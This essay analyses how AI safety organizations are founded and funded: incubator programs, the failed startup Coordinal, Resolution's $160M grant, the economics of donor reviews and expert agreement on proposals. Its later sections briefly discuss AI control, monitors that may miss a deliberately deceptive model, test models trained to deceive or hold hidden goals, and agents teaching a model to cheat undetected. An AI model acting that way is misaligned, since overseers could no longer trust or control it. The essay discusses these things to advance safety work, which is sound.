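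Another target was for the organizations to produce good safety research within two years, by early 2027, such as at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences. Research output is a better measure of a research incubator than money raised. Announcing targets before the program starts is good practice that larger programs could copy. There is no readily available count of how many of the 11 organizations are still operating or how many reached the funding target. At least two of the projects have stopped in their original form because their founders went on to work together on a venture called Coordinal, which later failed.

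### Help before and after the idea

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, helps founders at a later stage. Its Founders Residency gives three to six teams six months of office space among more than 25 AI safety organizations. The next cohort is due to start in January 2027. Constellation wants founders who have already chosen what to build and tested the plan with people who know the field. It refers people who are still exploring to a different fellowship.

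Constellation argues that explorers already have plenty of support, and that new organizations mostly struggle to find staff, structure and honest criticism. It therefore gives each team a staff member to advise them, a review after about four months and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. It provides no funding itself, takes no shares and teaches no curriculum. Solo founders can apply on the same terms as teams.

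If a team does well at Constellation, the residency may not be the main reason, since Constellation expects most teams to arrive with funding. But desks and introductions cost far less than two years of salary, so the program can be worthwhile even if it helps each team only a little. Hasan and Koning's bootcamp study suggests that teams are most likely to learn from neighbors they don't already know, and many residents probably will know each other already because Berkeley's AI safety community is small.

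Other programs differ in what they decide first. Fifty Years' course has a track for scientists and engineers interested in AI safety who may not have decided to found anything. Prince and Josh list Fifty Years and Seldon Lab among the organizations that want to fund for-profit safety startups, so both lean toward a company before a founder has chosen between a company and a nonprofit. Halcyon Futures finds a leader first, then helps them start a new project. The Future of Life Foundation first identifies an organization it thinks should exist, then looks for founders.

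| Program | Settled at the start | Still to find | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def/acc | A person and a broad theme | A cofounder, an idea and a company | A stipend, then up to $250,000 |
| Catalyze Impact | A person committed to AI safety | A cofounder, a full plan and a legal form | Trial projects, advisers and a stipend on request |
| Fifty Years' AI safety track | A scientist or engineer | A decision to found a company | Training and mentors |
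| Constellation | Founders and a tested plan | Staff, advice and often more money | Office space and introductions |
| Atlas Computing | A neglected problem | An expert to lead the work | A plan, milestones and early funders |

A person could go through several of these programs in turn. Ronak Mehta, who founded Coordinal, went through two but did not end up with a lasting organization.

### Why Coordinal closed

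Mehta finished MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, in the fall of 2024. He left his job as a machine learning engineer and applied to Catalyze. While preparing his application, he scored possible projects against several criteria and chose to work on automating safety research with AI, an idea he hadn't seriously considered before. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change, and AI agents would write the code, run it and report the results.

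Catalyze had therefore found someone willing to start an organization before he was committed to an idea. The matching was less successful, as Mehta and his first partner separated in late January 2025. He began working with Jacques Thibodeau, another Catalyze participant with a similar project. They spent much of the next few months applying for grants from ARIA, Open Philanthropy and two other funders, and got none.

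In April, an investor who had turned both of them down at Catalyze agreed to put in $125,000. The founders hadn't decided whether Coordinal should be a nonprofit or a company, and eventually Mehta spent a day registering it as a company. More than half the money would go to computing and contractors. The rest would cover two Bay Area salaries for at most six months, so they soon needed to raise money again.

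That September they joined Fifty Years' AI safety track and looked for something customers would buy. They considered selling tools for overseeing AI agents. Mehta says everyone in the group learned that strong venture funding would require large sacrifices in their safety plans, and that investors mostly wanted security software that companies could add to their AI systems. He and Thibodeau split up in October. Mehta started again with a third partner in November, and they parted in January 2026.

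Mehta then made a final effort alone. He worked on improving Coordinal's system on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks for AI agents, where a score of 1 matches a reference solution. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised its average score from 0.55 to 1.62. The system scored well above the reference on only three tasks, which pulled up the average, but an outsider could still understand the result. The user-facing product went much worse, and a friend who tried it in February couldn't work out the interface.

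Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had been talking to Mehta since December. It asked about a budget for automating research replication, and he proposed $1 million for a year. In April it said no, citing a lack of research experience. By then he was burned out and had decided not to continue without funding.

Mehta blames himself for much of this. He was trying to be founder, research engineer and cloud engineer at once. He also thinks he should have worked on the benchmark six to ten months earlier instead of building a platform that he rarely thought was ready to show anyone. Castillo's team at Entrepreneurs First felt pushed to show progress every week, whether or not it was making something people wanted, and Coordinal could have used some of that pressure.

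It also faced unusually strong competition. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI agents, overtook an early version of Mehta's system, and several of his other tools later appeared as features in larger companies' products. He concludes that outsiders can rarely build safety tools of this kind faster than the leading AI companies. For funders, this creates a serious risk that a useful tool will lose most of its value while its founders are still applying for money.

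Mehta's most surprising conclusion is that a small grant can do harm if it keeps founders going without letting them do the work. Funders can still run cheap early tests, but each test has to end with a decision. Entrepreneurs First pays for 12 weeks and then either invests or stops. Coordinal's $125,000 came with no decision date or agreed result, so Mehta carried on through the split with Thibodeau and one more partnership. A funder could have offered him $50,000 for three months' work on RE-Bench and specified the score that would lead to a larger grant.

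Mehta now thinks he should have trusted his doubts about his partners sooner, or worked alone from the start. He also thinks funders want cofounders partly to protect themselves. Working alone might have spared him some painful separations, but it would have left even more of those three jobs to him. He doesn't describe the disagreements, so we can't tell whether better matching would have prevented them. Most founders who fail don't publish such a frank account, and others may have failed for different reasons.

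### Resolution: backing people with a record

In June 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down, a group of established researchers launched a nonprofit called Sequent. One founder, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small alignment organization. The other five founders also came from the institute and Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*, under a heading that quoted the group's view that "alignment is not on track".

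Sequent wants better reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations that are hard to test. One of its methods is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess claims that would otherwise be too difficult to check. The researchers hope to prove that, under certain assumptions, training a system this way makes unsafe behavior acceptably unlikely. They also want a better theory of what neural networks learn, because training might not reach a safe outcome even if one exists in theory.

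They don't expect any one approach to work, so they plan to pursue several in one organization and use AI to speed them all up. They hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Each research area will have a director with wide freedom over its agenda, culture and hiring, and the choice of areas will depend partly on who joins.

The organization soon exceeded its fundraising goal. It then changed its name to Resolution and announced a $160 million grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, compared with about four months for Mehta's rejection. Of the total, $108 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs, which are measures of its growth rather than of its research success.

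The same funder declined to spend $1 million on a founder with little research experience, then gave 160 times as much to very experienced researchers. This is consistent with Gompers and colleagues' finding that past success is one of the best predictors of future success, although they studied companies. Irving has helped develop widely used alignment methods and led research teams, and several of the founders had already worked together, so a funder could see much of what a cofounder trial is meant to reveal.

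In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that he was leaving the institute to return to the Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment nonprofit. No program had to persuade him to become a founder, so a talent investor would have added little. Yet Resolution also shows why funders look for new leads, because its founding drew on two existing groups. Resolution concedes in its launch announcement that the field lacks experienced researchers to found organizations and that it may worsen this shortage by hiring them. It doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring.

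Resolution intends to offset some of this by passing part of its grant to outside researchers and supporting smaller organizations. It is far too new for anyone to judge its research. Its success would be good evidence for giving proven researchers more money, but wouldn't show how to find researchers like Irving before they have a track record.

### Which ventures do alignment research

The ventures from these programs do very different kinds of work. Several work on AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Control could make a misaligned system safer to use without changing what it is trying to do.

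| Main work | Ventures | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory and experiments | Resolution, Aintelope, Live Theory | Mostly donors |
| Testing how AI agents behave over time | Anchor Research | Donors and research partners |
| Automating safety research | Coordinal, now closed | Donors or investors |
| AI control | Wiser Human, Luthien | Donors, perhaps customers later |
| Security of hardware and software | TamperSec, Convergent's hardware team, Atlas's planned FRO | Customers for TamperSec, donors for the others |
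| Other work related to AI risk | Netholabs, More Light, AI Leadership Collective | Investors for Netholabs, mostly donors for the others |

Of Catalyze's 11 organizations, two aimed directly at alignment. Aintelope simulates brain-like mechanisms, such as fear and social bonds, to learn whether they could make AI systems behave better. Live Theory is trying to develop research methods that adapt to new kinds of risk. Three others could support alignment research, Anchor Research through long-term tests and the two projects that became Coordinal through automated experiments. The rest worked on control, hardware security or topics further from alignment, such as Netholabs' models of the mouse brain and More Light's protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

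TamperSec is the clearest example of a venture that sells security. A data center can buy its box without having a view on how to align future AI systems, and can pay an expert to try to break the box. Luthien is harder to classify because it is a nonprofit but wants to turn research on control into software that organizations can use on their own AI systems. Wiser Human tests whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get around them, and is also exploring ways to earn money. Luthien and Wiser Human could both end up selling assurance to companies that use AI, which would give them customers but might leave less time for problems those customers don't yet have.

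## Can the startup model work for alignment research without a market test?

A talent investor can back a startup founder after a few conversations because most companies that should not have started will close when they fail to win customers or further investment. The ventures that work most directly on alignment, such as Resolution, Aintelope and Live Theory, lack this safeguard because they depend mostly on donors. A weak alignment group can keep publishing and hiring for as long as one donor likes it. The donor may never find out that the work was poor, because much of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet.

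The lack of a market test is the main objection to backing unproven founders in alignment. How serious it is depends on how well donors can themselves spot failures.

### What a bad review costs

Suppose a donor gives 20 new alignment teams $1 million a year each for three years. Five of the teams are good, meaning they will produce something important if funded for all three years. The donor spends $60 million, or $12 million per good team.

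Now suppose the donor reviews every team after a year and drops those that look weak. If the review judges 80% of both good and weak teams correctly, the donor keeps four of the five good teams and three of the 15 weak ones. The first year costs $20 million and the seven remaining teams cost another $14 million, or $8.5 million per good team kept. If the review is right only 60% of the time, the donor keeps three good teams and six weak ones, and the cost per good team rises to $12.7 million, which is more than if the donor had kept every team.

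| Review after one year | Good teams kept | Weak teams kept | Total cost | Cost per good team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | $60 million | $12 million |
| Right 80% of the time | 4 | 3 | $34 million | $8.5 million |
| Right 60% of the time | 3 | 6 | $38 million | $12.7 million |
| Lenient: keeps 95% of good teams, drops half of the weak ones | 4.75 on average | 7.5 on average | $44.5 million | $9.4 million |

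The review has to be right at least 62.5% of the time to be worth doing. Below that, the donor wastes more money on first-year funding for good teams it then drops than it saves by dropping weak ones.

The lenient review in the last row is right about as often as the 60% review (61% of the time), but it is much better value because it hardly ever drops a good team. Donors who doubt their own judgment should therefore cut only the teams that are clearly failing. The Ghanaian panels were also better at spotting weak firms than at ranking the rest.

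The number of good teams matters as well as the cost of each. The 80% review saves $26 million but loses one good team. If 15 more teams of the same quality exist, the donor could use that money to put them through the same process and expect three more good ones. If they don't exist, the donor may prefer to keep all 20.

Startups also get second opinions, as Google did after Bessemer turned it down. Suppose two donors review the teams separately, each is right 60% of the time, and a team continues if either wants to fund it. The cost per good team then falls from $12.7 million to $11.3 million. But this works only if the donors make different mistakes, so the benefit mostly disappears if they ask the same advisers.

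### Substitutes for customers

A donor and a team can agree in advance on what the team must show by a certain date to get more money. For example, a team might believe it can detect when a model is lying from the model's internal activity. An outside group could train some models to lie, and the team could agree to stop if, after nine months, its detector did no better than someone reading the models' answers. Such an agreement is harder to write for theoretical work, where a team may only be able to promise to find out whether a central assumption holds.

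The timing of the review matters too. In the earlier example, with a review after six months that is right 70% of the time, each good team costs $8.6 million, almost the same as with the more accurate review after a year. The earlier review loses slightly more good teams, but it frees the people in weak teams to do something else six months sooner.

Setting a stopping point is easier than acting on it, and even ARPA-E's program directors rarely end a project. A donor who has spent a year encouraging the founders may find it still harder, so it would help to have someone who has never met the founders decide whether to stop.

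AI developers are the closest thing alignment research has to customers. A company that tries a new training method on its own models will find out whether it works at full scale, and has a reason to drop the method if it slows the model down for no benefit. When a developer keeps using a method, that is good evidence in its favor.

A developer's lack of interest in a method is much weaker evidence about its quality than interest would be. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they mostly need methods for the next model they release. A method meant for systems far more capable than people could be excellent and still have no users. Developers may also use an outsider's idea without telling anyone.

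Replication is a more modest check, in which a second team repeats the main experiment. A donor could set aside 5% of a $1 million grant, or $50,000, for this, and AI agents that can rerun experiments should let that money pay for more replications. Replication would catch results that came from a coding error or a lucky choice of model. It can't show whether a result matters, just as Lean can't show whether a theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system.

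### How well experts judge safety proposals

Most donors rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree about AI safety research proposals, and whether AI models could predict the experts' preferences.

The study began with 93 proposals researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. An AI model inferred what questions might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four people judged each one, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner, and said how confident they were.

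Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement between people who had not talked to each other, which was 49% afterward across all judgments. It reached 68% only for judgments that people still felt strongly confident about after talking, which were less than a fifth of the comparisons.

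Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgments, keeping only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

The 77% therefore describes fairly easy cases. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research. Experts who share a mistaken belief would agree and still choose badly. Picking the better of two proposals is also a different task from deciding whether a team deserves another year of funding, so these figures can't be used directly in the cost example. They do suggest that a donor should be careful about acting on a single expert's opinion.

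Some disagreements had simple causes that discussion can fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These disagreements can last a long time even when both sides are careful.

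A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The paper's schedule supports the ten-minute figure. A donor reviewing a team after a year would have more time and could read the team's results, so the review might be considerably more accurate. No comparable study of such reviews seems to exist.

A donor could still borrow from the method by having reviewers first score each team on their own, then discuss their scores in pairs and state their confidence. The donor would end a grant only if reviewers from different pairs were strongly confident that the team was failing. This rule is similar to the lenient review in the example.

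AI reviewers can't yet replace the panel. The best model in the original test, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to 50%. Some models chose differently depending on which proposal came first. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, where this was less of a problem.

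Newer models still don't reliably match the researchers' judgments. Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near it. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck, or it could mean that the model's judgments follow a consistent standard that differs from the researchers'. The test counts any disagreement with the researchers as an error, so it can't show whose judgment was right.

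### Selling safety to get a market test

Some people would solve the problem by starting companies. They argue that if alignment as a whole is too big for anyone to know whether they are making progress, a founder should take on a smaller problem and let customers judge the solution. A company that sells nothing closes publicly, whereas a research group can spend years on the wrong question and fade away unnoticed. Companies can also raise far more money than safety charities and offer staff shares.

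Supporters add that nonprofits also have bad incentives, since their researchers need conference papers and their directors need to please a few grant-makers. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares companies with an idealized nonprofit.

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, accepts that nonprofits and companies both distort people's aims but thinks companies do so far more. A company has to please customers, who want something that helps them now, while a nonprofit has to please funders, who usually want to improve the world too. Woods advises people to try a nonprofit first and consider a company if the few donors able to pay for expensive research turn them down.

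Mehta and Thibodeau followed roughly this path with Coordinal and found that investors mostly wanted security software. This is only one case, but it shows that the market test may not measure what a safety founder cares about. A company that filters rude answers out of a customer service chatbot could easily pass the test without learning anything about aligning more capable systems.

Supporters of alignment startups also disagree about risk. Some argue that the biggest opportunities often have the lowest chance of success, and that startups are the best way to pursue them. Others reply that a founder with only one company may take on the risk tolerance of a funder who has a hundred and can survive many failures. One proposal is for safety startups to put some of their shares in a common trust, so that they all gain if one does extremely well. That would protect founders' savings, but it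 wouldn't make an unlikely research idea any more likely to work.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for alignment. A small safety company's best chance of earning its investors a large return may be a sale to a large AI developer, which will pay more for a method its competitors don't have. Yet a good alignment method is most useful if every developer adopts it. Defenders of companies answer that secret research is better than none, and that firms sometimes give valuable inventions away, as Volvo did with the three-point seat belt. But a young company that has promised its investors a return is much less able to do this than Volvo was.

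Donors can support companies without treating them like charities. In a 2025 call for projects on testing AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy accepted for-profit applicants but said it would hold them to a higher standard. That seems right for work that customers might pay for anyway, because a donor's money makes more difference when it pays for something customers won't, such as publishing the full results.

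### Can a company's structure protect its aims?

People who worry about investors' influence often recommend registering as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), is skeptical of this and of the more elaborate arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic adopted. OpenAI gave its nonprofit parent control of the business and limited what investors and employees could earn, while Anthropic gave extensive control to an outside trust.

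Weiss argues that whoever supplies a company's money, computing power or expertise can pressure its directors even without formal control. Even directors who care only about the public may give in to keep the company from failing. Outsiders may also know too little about the technology to notice a danger in time.

Limits on profit have their own weaknesses. A large technology company may invest to get early access to a product, and capping its return won't affect that motive. Investors with less to gain from future growth may also be less willing to give up money now for safety measures that pay off later. Even without a special legal form, directors of Delaware corporations can spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to the company's long-term value, and courts rarely overrule them.

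These structures also make it harder to raise money and hire people. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, written for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Weiss says this will be hardest on startups without the fame and talent of OpenAI or Anthropic. Practically every new alignment company is in that group.

Weiss writes about companies that build advanced AI, but a five-person company that tests other people's models may be influenced less by its investors than by its largest customer, which could be the developer whose models it is supposed to criticize. A contract that lets the company publish its findings, along with enough other customers to survive losing that developer, would probably protect its independence better than an unusual legal form. A donor could help by covering a few months of costs if a developer cancels a contract after an unwelcome result.

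### Does alignment need more founders?

The case for more organizations applies whether or not they are companies. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception, argued that the field needed more groups because many talented people wanted to work on AI safety and existing groups weren't growing fast enough to hire them. He acknowledged that founding Apollo made him biased.

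Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued in 2025 that people in AI safety admire researchers and writers too much, compared with those who found organizations or help the field grow. In his view, this drives talented founders elsewhere and slows the field's growth. He wants founders to have more status and an easier path to starting a group. Like Hobbhahn, he has an interest in the outcome, since MATS trains people who then need jobs.

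Both arguments are plausible, and MATS and Apollo show how much a good founder can add. But a surplus of applicants doesn't prove that the field is short of organizations. It may instead be short of people who can supervise the applicants, and a new group needs supervisors as much as an existing one does. If an experienced researcher leaves a group of 20 to start a group of five, the field may end up with one more organization but supervision for fewer people. Resolution admits that it may cause this kind of harm.

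A founder who wasn't already leading research adds the most, because nobody loses a supervisor. Programs that recruit from outside the field, or promote capable people whose current employers underuse them, therefore address Hobbhahn's concern better than programs that persuade established leads to move. However, founders who weren't already leads are also the hardest for donors to judge.

Higher status could also attract the wrong people. Founding an alignment group now brings little prestige and an uncertain salary, which probably discourages people who mainly want to be founders. Founders' motives matter less in business, because even someone who starts a company for the prestige needs customers. In alignment, a persuasive founder with poor judgment could raise money for years. Kidd's proposal would be safer if donors also gave founders credit for closing a group that wasn't working.

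Hobbhahn has warned that commercial decisions are easy to rationalize one at a time, and that a founder can end up on a path that is hard to leave. One can therefore accept his argument for more organizations and still be strict about which of them continue.

### Matching the work to the model

Alignment research includes several kinds of work, and the lack of a market is a bigger problem for some of them than for others.

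| Work | Who would notice if it were poor | Most suitable model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for evaluating and monitoring AI | Companies that build or use AI | Talent investor or fellowship | Customers pay for reassurance |
| Shared datasets, software and test models | Other researchers, by not using them | FRO | The field changes before they are ready |
| New training methods | AI developers that try them | Coordinated research program | They work only on current models |
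| Theory | A few specialists | A proven research lead, or small grants to individuals | Nobody knows when to stop |

Tools for evaluating and monitoring AI fit the startup model best. A bank that lets AI agents move money will want to know if one of them misbehaves, and a founder can talk to 50 such companies in 12 weeks. But the bank may mainly want to satisfy its regulator, and so accept a monitor that catches ordinary errors but misses a model that is deliberately hiding something. Donors could pay an outside group to attack these products and publish the results, which would give customers a reason to care whether a monitor catches deliberate deception.

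Shared infrastructure suits an FRO. For example, an FRO could build a collection of models trained to deceive or to pursue hidden goals, and other groups could test their detection methods on them. Whether those groups used the models would be a rough market test, because they would ignore models that were unrealistic or hard to use.

New training methods often compete, and an organization that develops one has a reason to favor it. A program director could fund several teams and have an independent group compare their methods on the same models. Work on training methods is the part of alignment most like BEEST's contest between batteries, although a low rate of deception on today's models is a much less reliable target than a price per kilowatt-hour.

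Theory has no customers and often no product, so an FRO doesn't suit it either, but it can be cheap. If a theorist costs $150,000 a year, a donor could support 20 of them for three years for $9 million, less than a sixth of what the 20 teams in the earlier example cost. At that price, the donor doesn't need an accurate review after 12 months and can put off the hard decision until one of the theorists wants to hire a team. A donor can reasonably give a researcher with Irving's record much more money from the start.

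The boundaries between these kinds of project can shift. Resolution combines theory with experiments and computing, so it costs far more than a small group doing only theory. If theorists found a way to prove that a monitoring tool can't miss certain kinds of behavior, companies might pay for it. Whatever the founders call a project, a donor should judge it by who could tell that it was failing, and how soon.

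### What a founder still has to be good at

AI agents can now do part of an alignment researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

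However, someone had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found something similar in AI research more generally. Each model received a fixed research problem and designed experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. On eight such tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert who had tried each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The efficiency estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4, but even the low end is better than the experts.

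Models do less well when they have to choose what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the researchers on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. A good proposal might not resemble anything published that year, so the study measures how well models anticipate researchers rather than the quality of the models' ideas.

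Together with the TASTE results, these studies suggest that a founder's skill at running experiments is becoming less important. A founder who picks the wrong failure to study, or measures it badly, can now have a hundred agents optimizing the wrong thing. For example, if the measure is how often a model admits to cheating, the agents may find a method that teaches the model to cheat in ways it doesn't recognize as cheating. The founder has to anticipate this, or at least get suspicious when a result looks too good.

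Programs could choose people by giving each candidate the same AI agents, a week, $5,000 of computing power and a vague worry such as "the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching." The candidate would have to turn the worry into something measurable, direct the agents and explain what the results do and don't show. The organizers could also plant an error in one of the agents' reports to see who catches it. With 50 candidates, the computing would cost $250,000. Nobody has shown that such a trial predicts who will lead a good research group, but it resembles the job more than an interview or a 48-hour business sprint does.

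It would also change what makes a good founding team. Two people who choose problems well and can persuade AI developers to take their findings seriously may not need ten research engineers. They will need money for computing, and each will need a partner willing to say when they are asking the wrong question.

### How much time is there?

All these programs take years to produce results. Convergent's British teams launched about ten months after their residency began. At that pace, a team that began a residency in January 2027 would launch in November and finish its three to seven years of work between late 2030 and late 2034.

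The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal. If they are right, an FRO that launches in late 2027 may find within weeks of opening that AI can do most of its planned work.

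Forecasts like this can change quickly. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Current models also have clear weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But those results are for the models of late 2026, and AI can now change a lot in a year. On Sherburn's measure of experimental skill, the best models have been doubling their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores on the same tasks have doubled only about every 15 months, so it's hard to say how much faster research as a whole is getting.

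A short deadline favors people who can start quickly. Suppose a new group takes a year to become productive, while an established group needs three months to put the same money to good use. If 18 months remain, the new group gets six productive months and the established one gets 15, or two and a half times as many. If five years remain, the established group gets only about 19% more. A donor who takes the 2027 forecast seriously should therefore give more to existing groups and proven leads, even if new founders would be the better investment over a decade.

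New groups can still be useful on a short timetable if they make something that both human researchers and AIs doing research will need. A careful measure of deception or a set of realistic test models could become more valuable once thousands of AI agents are trying to improve alignment, because it would give them a better target. A small team might build a first version in six months. Theory is harder to plan for, since AI might soon do it better than people or might produce more theories than anyone can check.

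Donors don't know which timetable is right, but they can choose grant lengths that allow for that. They might fund six months of work, ask the group to finish something others can use in that time, and renew the grant if the work still seems worth having people do. A five-year commitment makes sense for a group whose work would matter on either timetable, such as one that maintains tests for each new generation of models. It is much riskier for a plan that assumes human researchers will still be doing most of the experiments in 2031.
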